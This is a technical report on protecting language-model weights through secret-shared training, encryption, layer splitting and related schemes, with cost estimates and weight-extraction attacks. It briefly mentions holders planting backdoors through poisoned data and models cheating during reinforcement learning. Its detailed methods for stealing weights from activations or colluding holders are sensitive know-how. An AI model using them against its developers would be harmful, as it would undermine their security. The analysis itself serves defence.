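The holders process many tokens in one batch and add up the weight gradients before sending anything. With replicated sharing, each holder sends one number per weight per batch, however many tokens the batch contains. With Beaver triples, the holders also have to open a copy of each weight matrix under a fresh mask for every batch, because the weights change after each one.

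Backpropagation also needs the slope of every nonlinear step. The holders can compute the slopes during the forward pass and keep them as shares. Xie and colleagues do this in VeilTune, their system for fine-tuning a language model on shares, so its backward pass consists only of multiplications. The backward pass sends about a seventh as much data as the forward pass.

### Tiny numbers and lasting errors

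Most language model developers update the weights with a method called Adam or a close variant. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, called the first moment, and a running average of their squares, called the second moment. It divides the first moment by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the learning rate.

If a weight's gradient is steadily 0.001, its first moment is 0.001 and its second is 0.000001. Dividing the first moment by the square root of the second, which is also 0.001, gives 1. A weight with tiny gradients can therefore change as fast as one with large gradients.

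When a model is trained on shares, the second moment can be too small to represent. With 16 binary digits after the point, the smallest positive number is 1/65,536, or about 0.000015. A second moment of 0.000001 therefore rounds to zero, and dividing by its square root can change the weight by an almost arbitrary amount. When Xie and colleagues trained a model to classify film reviews, 91% of the second moments were too small to represent.

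They multiply every gradient by 8,192 before the update. In the example, the first moment becomes 8.192 and the second 67.1. The square root of 67.1 is 8.192, so dividing the first moment by it still gives 1.

The holders also need a square root method that works for both very large and very small numbers. They compare the secret value with 41 powers of two to find its rough size, then scale it to between ½ and 1, where two steps of Newton's method are enough. For example, they would divide 67.1 by 128 to get 0.524. Nobody sees which power of two the system chose. Doing this for every weight takes a lot of traffic. VeilTune's update sends about 25 kilobytes per trained weight per step.

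Rounding can also erase small weight updates. Suppose each update should move a weight by a quarter of the smallest representable amount. Rounding to the nearest value leaves the weight unchanged every time, even though 1,000 updates should have moved it by 250 times that amount. Stochastic rounding solves this by rounding up a quarter of the time and down the rest, so the weight moves by the right amount on average.

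In Keller and Sun's tests, 16 binary places with stochastic rounding worked about as well as higher precision, while 16 places with ordinary rounding did worse. With eight places, training failed. In *Orca*, Jawalkar, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier systems used insecure, low-overhead methods for stochastic rounding on shares, such as having each party trim its own share. They built the first secure protocol for this rounding, but it adds significant overhead. VeilTune still lets each party trim its own share, so the same objection seems to apply to it.

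The occasional failures of local trimming also do more damage in training. A failure while the model is answering a question ruins only that answer, but a failure during training puts a wrong number into Adam's running averages, which distorts all later updates.

VeilTune checks whether any gradient is larger than 10. Normal gradients are around 1 or less, while a failure typically produces values of about ten million. The holders multiply the whole update by the secret bit this check produces, so a bad step changes nothing and neither party learns that it happened. In one run without this check, accuracy was 52.7% instead of 65.7% on a yes-or-no task where guessing gives about 50%.

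Skipping every step that contains a failure won't work for large training runs. VeilTune skipped between a tenth and a half of its steps, which works out to roughly one failure per 5,000 tokens. A developer training a large model from scratch may use batches of 16 million tokens. At that failure rate, every batch would contain thousands of failures and the holders would skip every step, so they would need exact truncation.

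### From digits to photographs

*SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017) introduced the first privacy-preserving system for training neural networks. Two servers that must not collude trained a network with about 118,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits. They spent about 81 of the 82 hours this took preparing multiplication triples.

Three years later, the three-party system *FALCON* (2020) trained the same network in ten minutes, not counting preparation. For larger image networks, *FALCON* timed a single iteration and extrapolated. Training AlexNet, a network from 2012, on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, would have taken about 17 months, or more than five years with malicious security.

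Keller and Sun were more careful about accuracy, and trained a digit classifier with about 431,000 weights to 99.2%, within 0.2 percentage points of the same network trained without protection. Watson, Wagh and Popa, in *Piranha* (2022), made training 16 to 48 times faster by moving the arithmetic to GPUs. However, their version of VGG, a larger image network, reached 55% accuracy, compared with 67% for ordinary training. Jawalkar and colleagues attribute the loss to crude approximations, and got better results from much smaller networks by following a training method that machine learning researchers had already tested at low precision.

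| System | Parties | Network and images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohassel and Zhang, 2017 | two | 118,000 weights, digits | 82 hours |
| *FALCON*, 2020 | three | 118,000 weights, digits | 10 minutes |
| Keller and Sun, 2022 | three | 431,000 weights, digits | 3.6 hours |
| Watson and colleagues, 2022 | two to four | VGG, photographs | just over a day |
| Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024 | two and a dealer | thousands of weights, photographs | 45 minutes to 59.6% accuracy, 112 minutes to 69% |

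All of these results except Keller and Sun's first three-party one omit something important for a fair comparison, such as preparation or the accuracy of the network that the parties actually trained on shares. The networks are also tiny compared with language models.

Keller and Sun also tested training with more holders or stronger protection. The table gives the time to train the network with 431,000 weights for one pass over the 60,000 digit images. They estimated most of these figures from ten batches.

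| Holders | Corrupted holders tolerated | Security | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | semi-honest | 9 minutes | 0.8 TB |
| 3 | 1 | malicious | 83 minutes | 9 TB |
| 10 | 4 | semi-honest | 36 hours | 434 TB |
| 3 | 2 | semi-honest | 4 days | 272 TB |
| 10 | 9 | semi-honest | 33 days | 13,900 TB |

An international project might well want ten holders and a high threshold, but training is about 5,500 times slower under the strongest arrangement in the table than under the weakest.

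### Fine-tuning a language model

VeilTune applies all this to RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million weights. Those weights are public, but the adapter that tunes the model for a particular task is secret. To a matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or about a million entries, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices with 8,192 entries in total, and training changes only the thin matrices. VeilTune does this for two matrices in each of the last eight layers, so it trains about 131,000 weights.

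The two parties are a service provider, which owns the adapter, and a data owner, which has the training examples. Neither wants to show the other what it has. Xie and colleagues' method relies on a dealer and is secure only against semi-honest adversaries.

The data owner runs the first 16 layers on its own machine, because they contain only public weights. It then splits the activations into shares, and the two parties run the last eight layers, the backward pass and the Adam update together. They train on 32 examples at a time, for 100 or 150 steps. They skip the padding that normally makes all the examples in a batch equally long, which nearly halves the data they send but reveals how long each example is.

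Xie and colleagues ran the system on two servers with one A100 GPU each and a 3-gigabit connection. The data owner had only 16 examples of each class.

| Task | Average tokens | Steps skipped | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, VeilTune | Time | Traffic per party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 17 | 10% | 86.7% | 86.4% | 2.5 hours | 3.9 TB |
| News topics | 56 | 40% | 87.6% | 87.0% | 6.1 hours | 10.7 TB |
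| Whether one text implies another | 68 | 40% | 66.5% | 65.0% | 6.5 hours | 11.4 TB |
| Yelp reviews | 100 | 50% | 92.0% | 90.3% | 11.8 hours | 20.5 TB |

Training over a 200-megabit connection with a 40-millisecond delay took 28 hours on the film reviews and more than five days on the Yelp reviews. The times exclude the dealer's preparation, which adds about a quarter to the traffic.

On film reviews, VeilTune was 26 times faster than training all of RoBERTa-large's weights under MPC, which took 65.9 hours. Another group measured the 65.9 hours on different hardware, which may explain part of the difference. The 17-fold reduction in traffic is a fairer comparison, because traffic doesn't depend on machine speed. Training fewer weights in fewer layers probably accounts for much of that reduction.

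Avoiding backpropagation would not reduce the amount of data the parties send. One alternative nudges all the weights at random, compares the results of two forward passes, and moves the weights in the better direction. It needed 929 steps to get close to its best accuracy, while Adam, which uses backpropagation, needed 58. In total, the alternative would have sent about 24 times as much data.

Earlier systems saved time by showing the data owner some intermediate results during training. The data owner could use the results from one training step to make a copy of the secret adapter that agreed with it on 99.2% of film reviews. Much of that agreement was possible without the attack, since a model the data owner trained without any help already agreed on 90.6%. The gain is clearer on the harder task of judging whether one text implies another, where the data owner's own model agreed on 72.4%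 and the copy on 93.0%.

Showing only the model's final scores was not much safer. Using the scores from a single step, agreement on film reviews reached as high as 97.8% when the data owner added public sentences to the batch as extra questions.

VeilTune doesn't provide joint custody, because it gives the finished adapter to the service provider in readable form. The two parties could skip that last step and keep the adapter in shares, but they would then have to run it under MPC as well.

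### Training under encryption

Homomorphic encryption can also hide a model during training. *QUOTIENT* (2019) gave a training time of more than a year for a three-layer digit classifier trained this way. Keller and Sun cite a system from 2020 that took eight days. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, trained a small digit classifier in about 50 minutes, though on only 4,800 images. It reached 90.35% accuracy, compared with 90.41% from ordinary training. Keeping the work on the GPU made training 49 times faster than in Mihara's CPU version.

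For language models, researchers have so far encrypted only the fine-tuning. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025) divides the work for Llama-3.2-1B between a client and a server. The server holds the public weights unencrypted and multiplies them by encrypted activations. At every layer, the client decrypts each result, applies the nonlinear steps, adds the effect of its adapter, encrypts the new activations, and sends them back.

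The client can therefore read the adapter and all the activations, but the server can't read either. The setup suits a hospital that wants to train on patient records without buying GPUs. It would not keep the server's weights secret, because the client could solve for them from the activations.

According to Xie and colleagues, a 2025 method by Rho and colleagues encrypts the adapter under the data owner's key. The server can't read the adapter, but the data owner can decrypt it. For several organisations to control the adapter jointly, they would have to split that key among them, and no one has published a test of this with a language model.

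### A century of traffic

Training a large model from scratch on shares would be far harder than fine-tuning one. For example, Llama 3.1 405B, whose design Meta published in 2024, has 126 layers and represents each token with 16,384 numbers. Its feed-forward networks are 53,248 numbers wide, and its keys and values are each 1,024 numbers wide. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens.

If three holders use replicated sharing with 64-bit numbers and semi-honest security, each holder sends one 8-byte number per result, as in serving. *HawkEye* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a tool for predicting the traffic of these protocols, counts it the same way.

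In the forward pass, a layer's linear steps produce

3 × 16,384 + 2 × 1,024 + 2 × 53,248 = 157,696

numbers per token. In the backward pass, the holders need one error for each input to a matrix. Matrices with the same input can share a combined result, which leaves

3 × 16,384 + 53,248 = 102,400.

The total is 260,096 numbers per layer. With 126 layers and 8 bytes per number, that is 262 megabytes per token. For 15.6 trillion tokens, each holder would send about 4 × 10²¹ bytes. This would take 104 years at 10 terabits per second, roughly three times the speed of the connections in World's iris system.

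That is a lower bound because it includes only the linear layers. The table adds rough estimates for some of the other steps, assuming texts of 8,192 tokens and batches of 16 million tokens. The figures for activation functions and Adam use VeilTune's traffic per value, although VeilTune has two parties and a dealer instead of three holders.

| Part of training | Sent per holder per token |
|---|---|
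| Linear layers, forward and backward | 0.26 GB |
| Weight gradients | 0.0002 GB |
| Attention scores, before softmax | 0.5 GB |
| Activation functions | 6 GB |
| Adam | 0.6 GB |

At that rate, training would take almost 3,000 years on the same connection. A simpler activation function would help most. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent would also help. In Keller and Sun's tests with photographs, that change cut the traffic to about a quarter with no loss of accuracy. But it's doubtful that a large language model would still train well without Adam, which developers use for good reason.

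A faster connection would make a much bigger difference. If each holder had 16,000 GPUs, about as many as Meta used, and every GPU had its own 400-gigabit link to the other holders, the linear layers would take two months instead of a century. All the steps in the table would take less than five years. But a network like that is realistic only if the three holders are on the same campus, where they would be much less independent.

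Arithmetic would then become the main limit. Meta's run took about 31 million GPU-hours, or 80 days on 16,000 H100s. Using the GPU's fast integer circuits, each holder would need roughly 36 to 54 times as long, or 8 to 12 years. With ten times as many GPUs, each holder could finish in about a year if the network were fast enough.

Distance matters less for training than for a chatbot, because each round of messages handles millions of tokens. VeilTune takes about 150 rounds per layer for a forward and backward pass, so a 126-layer model would take about 19,000 rounds per batch. Over about a million batches, holders 50 kilometres apart would wait four months for messages, and holders in London and New York would wait 42 years.

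Smaller runs are closer to feasible. For a model with the shape of Llama 3.1 8B and one trillion training tokens, the linear layers would take five and a half months at 10 terabits per second. *FALCON* used 32-bit shares, which are half the size and would reduce this time, but the lower precision might not be enough for a language model. Giving each party different layers, as Martic and colleagues proposed, would avoid most of the traffic but protect the weights less.

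### Training what nobody can inspect

Even if the holders could afford such a run, they would have trouble telling whether it was going well. Engineers normally watch the loss, a measure of the model's average error, and look inside the model when something goes wrong.

The holders can safely publish the loss after each batch, because a million 16-bit values total 2 megabytes, far too little to encode 405 billion weights. Other measurements need more care, because small disclosures add up. For example, *FALCON* reveals the rough size of a secret number whenever it divides or normalises, and *Piranha* reveals intermediate values during softmax.

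If the loss suddenly jumps, an engineer would want to know which layer caused it. The holders could run a program that finds the largest activation in each layer and reveals only those numbers, but all of them would have to review the program first, so it would be better to agree on a set of diagnostic programs before training begins. The engineers would also have to choose settings such as the learning rate on smaller models whose weights they can read, as Xie and colleagues did by testing learning rates without encryption. Settings that work for a small model don't always work for a large one, and a bad choice could waste months.

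VeilTune doesn't reveal to either party how many training steps it skips, so a fault could waste half of a run's steps without anyone noticing. The holders could reveal the total skipped every thousand steps, which would give away almost nothing about the weights.

Hardware failures would also be frequent. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, or about eight a day. Three holders with similar clusters would together have about one an hour, and each interruption would stop all three, because they need one another to multiply. They could restart from a secret-shared checkpoint, which would take up about 19 terabytes per holder for the weights and both of Adam's moments.

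Hiding the weights doesn't require hiding the training data, so the developer can still remove personal information or instructions for making weapons before training starts, and the holders can inspect the same files. If the data comes from several owners who want to keep it secret, nobody can inspect the full dataset, and one owner could slip in poisoned examples. A dishonest holder could also plant a backdoor during training unless the protocol is secure against malicious participants.

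Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, would be much slower because the model has to write its attempts one token at a time. Eight attempts at each of 100,000 problems, at 1,000 tokens per attempt, would come to 800 million tokens. At the estimated 74,000 tokens a day for a 70-billion-weight model using SIGMA on a very fast link, writing the attempts alone would take about 30 years.

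Someone also has to score the attempts. A program that tests code needs to read the code, and people need to read some attempts to check that the model isn't cheating. Whoever reads them gets high-quality material for distillation. The holders could score some tasks with a second model that is also secret-shared, but running arbitrary code on shares would be extremely slow.

Testing the finished model takes less time than training it. The same system would need 68 days to run a test of 10,000 questions with answers averaging 500 tokens. Evaluators could see the answers or only the final score. To check whether a little extra training would bring out a dangerous ability, they would have to do that training on shares too. Researchers who study a model's internal workings would face the strictest limits, because they need to see its activations.

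### Training only the last stage on shares

The holders could start from a model someone else has already trained and do only the last stage of training on shares. *FALCON* suggested this in 2020 to shorten private training. The base model could be public, as it is in VeilTune, or the developer could keep a readable copy of it and secret-share only what later training produces.

Training only a secret adapter, while the base weights stay fixed and readable, takes much less work. The holders can multiply the base weights by secret-shared activations without exchanging messages, although they still need messages to compute the activation functions. At VeilTune's rate, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B this way on a billion tokens would take about two months at 10 terabits per second. If the adapter were only in the last third of the layers and the training text were public, the holders could run the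 earlier layers normally and finish in about three weeks.

How much this protects depends on how hard the last stage is to repeat. In Xie and colleagues' experiments on copying, the provider had trained its adapter on up to 4,000 examples before the protocol began. The data owner, who had the public base and 16 examples per class, could train an adapter on its own that came within about four percentage points of the provider's on three of the tasks. On the hardest task, the gap was almost 12 points. An adapter that took a few thousand examples to train may not be worth hiding. A late stage that took months of reinforcement learning on private problems would be much harder to reproduce, but also much harder to run on shares.

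Secret-sharing only the last stage of training may hide the wrong part of a dangerous model. A model learns most of its knowledge of biology or computer security earlier, while training on large amounts of text, and the developer usually teaches it to refuse harmful requests afterwards. Someone who stole the base model would therefore get the dangerous knowledge without the refusals.

A late stage of training on shares can also reduce the deletion problem without solving it. Suppose a developer trains a base model in the ordinary way, splits its weights, and claims to have deleted the original. If the holders then continue training on the shares, any copy the developer kept falls behind the holders' model. The size of the gap depends on how much training the holders can pay for, and the developer could close part of it by training its old copy on the new model's answers.

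## Cheaper ways to divide a model, and what they give up

Training a large model on secret shares could take decades, and serving one this way is at least a thousand times slower than normal. Several groups have therefore tried to divide models so that each machine does ordinary arithmetic on readable numbers. These schemes are far faster than MPC, but most let a holder read part of the model, and a group of holders that would be too small to recover anything from secret shares can often work out much of the rest.

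### Giving each holder some of the layers

Martic and colleagues proposed a scheme in which Alice holds a model's first layer and Bob holds the others, so neither can run or train the model alone. To train it, Alice runs an example through her layer and sends Bob the activations. Bob runs the remaining layers, compares the result with the right answer, and passes the error back through his layers. He then sends Alice the error for her layer so that she can correct her weights.

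The machines only have to exchange activations where one holder's layers end and the next holder's begin. Speed depends a lot on the engineering. When Shrestha and colleagues split the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B between two servers on the internet, with three copies of each to catch wrong results, the speed fell from about 40 tokens per second to about one. That is still much faster than MPC.

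Shrestha and colleagues say nobody can reconstruct the model as long as one server is honest. That is true of the exact weights if the other servers only pool their files. But the pooled files would give them most of a trained model, and they could train a replacement for the missing layers.

### What it takes to replace a missing layer

Martic and colleagues call this the model completion problem. They ask how much training a thief who has all the training data and every layer except one would need to recover the original performance. They express the answer as a fraction of the original training, so 0.4 means that the thief needs 40% as many training steps as the developer did.

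Researchers trained several models, reset one part of each to random values, and trained them again. Retraining the whole model, rather than only the missing part, worked best in most cases. For two image classifiers, full recovery took 39% to 44% of the original training for AlexNet and 34% to 36% for ResNet50, almost regardless of which layer was missing.

That regularity may be an artifact of when the learning rate was cut. Training usually ends with such a cut, which brings a late jump in accuracy. In the retraining runs, the last useful cut seems to have come after 45,000 batches for AlexNet and 20,000 for ResNet50, which is 38% and 33% of the original runs. The models recovered fully just after those points, so a thief who cut the learning rate earlier might have finished earlier. Martic and colleagues describe their figures as upper bounds because they tried only a few ways of retraining.

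A thief who accepts a slightly worse model needs much less training to replace the missing parts. For ResNet50, recovering 90% of the original's improvement over an untrained model took 2% to 15% of the training the original had needed to reach that level. Like language models, ResNet50 has connections that carry each block's input past the block and add it to the output. Martic and colleagues think these connections make missing parts easier to replace.

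The location of the missing part mattered most in A3C, a system that learned to play Atari games. The table shows how much retraining full recovery took with the better of the two main retraining methods.

| Missing part of A3C | Share of all weights | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.6% | 66% |
| Second layer | 2.6% | 47% |
| Third layer | 2.9% | 39% |
| Fourth layer | 93% | 33% |
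| Output that chooses moves | 0.7% | 29% |
| Output that predicts the score | 0.04% | 11% |

The first layer has less than 1% of the weights but was twice as hard to replace as the layer with 93% of them. Resetting the first layer makes the later layers useless for a while because they depend on it. *Archilles’ Heel in Semi-open LLMs* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) also recommends hiding the layers nearest the input when a developer publishes the rest of a language model.

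Game-playing systems were generally harder to complete than image classifiers because a damaged player can't produce good games to learn from. Giving the thief a record of the trained system's games made this much easier. For the second layer of Rainbow, another Atari player, the retraining needed fell from 70% to 39%. The equivalent record for a language model is a log of its answers, and the holder of the last layer could easily collect one.

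The holders also see activations, which are more useful to an attacker than a log. Bob receives the output of Alice's layer for every example. If he also knows the examples, he can solve for her weights, as with any layer whose inputs and outputs are visible. If Alice had several layers, he could train a replacement to imitate their outputs, which should take far less work than learning the whole task again. Martic and colleagues mention that an attacker might have old activations but didn't test this, so their percentages probably overstate the protection.

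Activations can also reveal what users write. *Hidden No More* describes an attack that recovers prompts from the activations of models with public weights, even when the system shuffles the activations or adds noise. A holder with only some of the layers knows less about the model, which should make the attack harder, but promising users privacy would still be unwise.

### Pieces that stop fitting

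Layer splitting is also vulnerable to patient thieves. If thousands of strangers on the internet run a model together, each holding a few layers, someone could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every layer. Long (2024) argues in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that strangers will contribute computing power to such a network only if they can later earn money from the model, which they can't do if anyone can take a copy. He calls a model unextractable if getting a usable copy takes more computing power than training it from scratch.

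*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to change the weights periodically without changing what the model does, so that pieces from different times are incompatible. The researchers work at Pluralis Research, a company that builds this kind of network.

Suppose one participant's stage ends by multiplying by 6 and the next participant's stage begins by multiplying by 5, so together they multiply by 30. The participants pick a random number, say 2. The first multiplies its weight by 2 to get 12, and the second divides its weight by 2 to get 2.5, so the product is still 30. Later they do the same to the new weights with 5, which gives 60 and 0.5. A thief who copied the 12 before this change and the 0.5 after it has a model that multiplies by 6 instead of 30.

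In a real model, the stages meet in long lists of activations, so the random number becomes a random matrix *T*. If one stage ends with the weight matrix *V* and the next begins with *U*, the participants

1. choose a random *T* that has an inverse,
2. replace *V* with *VT*,
3. replace *U* with *T*⁻¹*U*, and
4. delete *T* and its inverse.

The product *VTT*⁻¹*U* equals *VU*, so the model's answers stay the same. For a model that represents each token with 2,048 numbers, *T* has about 4.2 million entries. A thief with pieces from different times would have to find the product of every *T* used between those times.

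Normalisation and the connections that bypass a layer complicate this, because they act on the activations without a weight matrix in between. Long and colleagues add four matrices to each layer to absorb the changes. These use about 10% more GPU memory but also improve security, because each stage then depends on the random matrices at both of its ends and works with its neighbours only if both are from the right time.

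The preferred matrices rotate the activations without stretching them, since repeated stretching would magnify rounding errors. Even with rotations, thousands of changes to 16-bit weights made the model unusable, so participants keep a more precise copy on disk and apply the changes there. Models updated this way still worked normally after 10,000 changes.

Changing the matrices every 30 seconds made a model with about one billion weights 3% slower to run and added 0.1% to its network traffic. Changing them every 100 steps during training added 1.6% to the training time. Three sizes of GPT-2 learned as well as they did without the changes. But the developer can't use Adam, which keeps an average of the squared gradients. Squaring removes the gradients' signs, so nobody can convert that average to match the new weights. Long and colleagues used Muon instead.

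The protection was tested on a version of Llama 3.2 1B by combining layers from different times. The resulting model was at first about as bad as one with random weights. Training it to predict text about as well as the original took at least 60% of the tokens that training from scratch needed to reach the same level, and about 80% with a stricter target.

These figures are high, but they fall short of Long's 2024 definition, which requires stealing the model to take more computing power than training a new one. Long and colleagues argue that even 10% of the training compute would be out of reach for most attackers. That argument is reasonable for a group of volunteers, but a government that wants a frontier model could probably supply 60%.

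### The same scheme with a few institutions

The scheme assumes that an attacker controls a small fraction of a very large network. Long and colleagues put the chance of collecting every stage at roughly

(*t* − 2) × (3*pr*)ˢ

where *p* is the attacker's fraction of the machines, *r* is the number of copies of each stage, *s* is the number of stages and *t* is the number of periods between changes. With 0.1% of the machines, ten copies and 16 stages, the chance over a whole year is less than one in a billion billion.

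The formula doesn't apply to joint custody, because it depends on the network assigning stages to machines at random, and under joint custody perhaps five institutions would each keep one stage for years. The scheme would still help against an attacker who breaks into one institution and then another a few months later. It protects readable layers in roughly the way that regular refreshing protects secret shares.

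The scheme does not protect against an attacker who takes all the pieces at once. Stages from the same period fit together perfectly, and so do stages from three consecutive periods, because neighbours know the latest matrix. With a change every 30 seconds, the attacker has about a minute and a half to take every piece. Police in one country could easily raid five data centres at the same time, an intruder could wait inside all five networks and copy everything at once, and holders who wanted to collude would only have to agree on a time. Anything that exposes all the holders together would usually let an attacker take the pieces within that window.

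Long-term holders also have ways to make old pieces fit:

- A holder is supposed to delete each random matrix but could secretly keep a running product of them. For the model above, this takes about 34 megabytes, however many changes there have been. Long and colleagues point out that whoever stores the product can undo the changes exactly. With it, a holder could convert an old copy of a neighbour's stage on the side where they meet.
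- Thieves with recorded activations could calculate the missing product if the model had processed the same text at both times. Long and colleagues consider this impractical in a large network that sends inputs to random machines. But when there are only five holders and one copy of each stage, any customer can send the same few thousand tokens in March and June.
- A model split among five institutions has only four boundaries to repair. In the retraining test, every layer was its own stage, so the boundaries between all 16 layers were broken. Fewer breaks should be easier to fix, although Long and colleagues don't report how much easier.

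They also tested everything on a single machine, with models of at most about 1.5 billion weights, so the delays in a real network are unknown. But dividing layers over the internet does work for larger models. They cite Petals, a volunteer system that generates six tokens per second with a 70-billion-weight model. SIGMA is projected to take 115 seconds per token for a model of that size, which is about 700 times as long.

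Pluralis's network keeps several copies of every stage so that it can keep running when participants leave. This also means that no single participant can stop the model, which Long calls the "No-Off Problem". To give each country a veto, a project would have to keep only one copy of each stage, so losing one data centre could destroy part of the model.

### Shuffled activations

Systems that shuffle the activations so that one party can do the nonlinear steps in the clear are much faster than full MPC, but they no longer look safe. At the ACL conference in July 2026, Li and colleagues presented an attack on such systems that stole copies of two small models. The copies at first predicted text noticeably worse than the originals, but at most six minutes of further training fixed this. The table gives each model's perplexity, which measures the uncertainty in its next-token predictions (lower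 is better).

| Version | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Stolen copy | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Stolen copy after further training | 32.43 | 21.15 |

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the copies become less accurate as models get larger, and they didn't test a model close to the size of today's best. But the number of queries needed grows only in proportion to the width of the model's widest layer, so size alone is a weak defence.

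Adding noise to shuffled results doesn't seem to protect the weights. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies systems that use homomorphic encryption for the linear layers and return noisy, shuffled results to the user. It finds that if the noise is small enough for the model to keep working, a user can recover an exact summary of the weights in a layer with 4,096 inputs, apart from their order, after 4,097 queries.

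A project that wants to keep weights secret should therefore treat shuffled activations as readable ones.

### Keeping only the important part secret

Some weights matter much more than others, so a developer could protect the important ones and let anyone see the rest. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), a project mostly from Microsoft, uses this approach to run models on cheap machines that might be stolen or hacked.

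One method uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each pattern is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. The ten strongest patterns in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can be stored as about 82,000 numbers, compared with almost 17 million for the whole matrix. A trusted machine keeps the strongest patterns from the most important matrices, and an untrusted machine gets everything else.

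Removing even a few patterns can ruin a model. Refael and colleagues removed fewer than ten from one type of matrix in a single layer of each of LLaMA2-7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2. For some types of matrix, perplexity rose from around 10 to thousands. Skipping whole layers near the start did more damage than skipping the last ones, which fits the results for A3C.

The two machines then have to work together without revealing the secret part. Suppose a weight is 37, of which 7 is secret and 30 is exposed, and the activation is 3. The trusted machine picks a random mask, 50, and computes 30 × 50 = 1,500 in advance. It sends 3 + 50 = 53 to the untrusted machine, which returns 30 × 53 = 1,590. The trusted machine subtracts 1,500 to get 90, then adds its own 7 × 3 = 21 to get 111, which is 37 × 3. In the real system the numbers wrap around, so the masked activation looks completely random.

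Refael and colleagues proved that these messages reveal nothing about the secret part to an untrusted machine that follows the protocol. But their proof that the model is safe from theft also assumes that the exposed part doesn't help a thief rebuild the model, beyond what the thief could learn by asking it questions. They call such a split "safe" and hypothesize that all large language models have one. *SLIP-SEC* (2025), a companion paper, defines these conditions more carefully, but its guarantees still depend on the split being safe.

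The evidence for safety comes from attempts to repair the exposed part. Keeping only the single strongest pattern secret isn't enough, because the untrusted machine can solve for it after a small number of queries. Refael and colleagues hid more patterns, then trained the exposed part of Phi-2 on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. This restored only some of the performance, and less when the trusted machine did more of the work. But they trained only a small adapter, for ten passes over one dataset. Someone stealing a model worth billions of dollars would use far more data and computing power, and Martic and colleagues' experiments suggest that the number of missing weights is a poor guide to how long a repair would take.

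The trusted machine is the larger problem for joint custody. It must compute a new cancelling value for every mask, so it keeps complete copies of the important matrices. Whoever controls that machine can read them and, if the exposed part is readily available on cheap devices, has the entire model.

Several holders could replace the trusted machine by secret-sharing the strongest patterns among themselves. This would make their files much smaller, because everyone could store the exposed part in readable form. It would save much less time, because the activations would still have to stay in shares and the nonlinear steps, which account for most of MPC's traffic, would not change.

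*OML* (2024) proposes several ways for an owner to publish a model and keep some control over it. Scrambling the program adds almost nothing to the running time, but it protects the model only until someone understands the scrambling. Cryptographic versions are much stronger but very slow. In OML 1.0, the version that is ready to use, the owner publishes all the weights and keeps secret only a list of questions and answers. The owner trains the model to give those answers, and each question-answer pair serves as a fingerprint. A model with 7 billion weights can learn about 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy.

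If the owner suspects that a company is using the model without paying, the owner can ask the company's model a few of the secret questions. This might deter a business that has something to lose in court. It wouldn't stop anyone from copying the weights, and the owner can't test a copy that a thief runs in private.

### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | What one holder sees | What a coalition gets | Overhead | Can it train a model? | Is there a proof? |
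|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing with MPC | Random numbers | Nothing below the threshold, everything at it | A thousandfold or more | Only small models so far | Yes |
| Layer splitting | Its own layers and the activations it handles | Its members' layers and a head start on the rest | Mostly network delay | Yes | No |
| Unextractable Protocol Models | The same, in changing coordinates | The whole model, if it has every stage from the same minute or so | 3% for serving and 1.6% for training, plus network delay | Yes, but not with Adam | Only a probability estimate for small attackers |
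| Shuffled activations | Shuffled activations, from which it can recover a small model's weights | The whole model | Tens of times less than full MPC | Built for serving | No, and attacks exist |
| SLIP | Most of the weights, or all the important ones if it runs the trusted machine | The whole model | Small, apart from preparing the masks | Built for serving | Yes, if the split is safe |
| OML 1.0 | The whole model | The whole model | Low | Yes, by its owner | No |

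### Layers for training, shares for serving

Layer splitting is most attractive for training, where secret sharing is least practical. Llama 3.1 405B represents each token with 16,384 numbers. A holder in the middle of the chain would send that many numbers forward and an equally long list of errors back. At 16 bits per number, that is about 66 kilobytes per token, 4,000 times less than the linear layers alone would need under replicated sharing. Sending this data for all 15.6 trillion training tokens at 10 terabits per second would take about nine and a half days, compared with a century under replicated sharing. Long and colleagues cite a public run in 2025 that used layer splitting to train a model with 7.5 billion weights over the internet.

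The holders could then secret-share the finished model. Each would split its own layers into shares, send the shares to the others, and delete the originals. Nobody would ever have had a complete copy, which would not be true if a developer trained the model alone or used secret sharing only for a late stage of training.

A model divided this way would be most vulnerable during the months of training. Suppose five holders have consecutive parts of the model. Holder 1 knows what goes into holder 2's layers, and holder 3 knows what comes out. If they combine what they know, they have millions of examples from every batch, all produced with the same weights, and can train a copy of holder 2's part. Holders 3 and 5 can copy holder 4's part in the same way. Holders 1, 3 and 5 could therefore rebuild something close to the whole model, even if the other two were honest.
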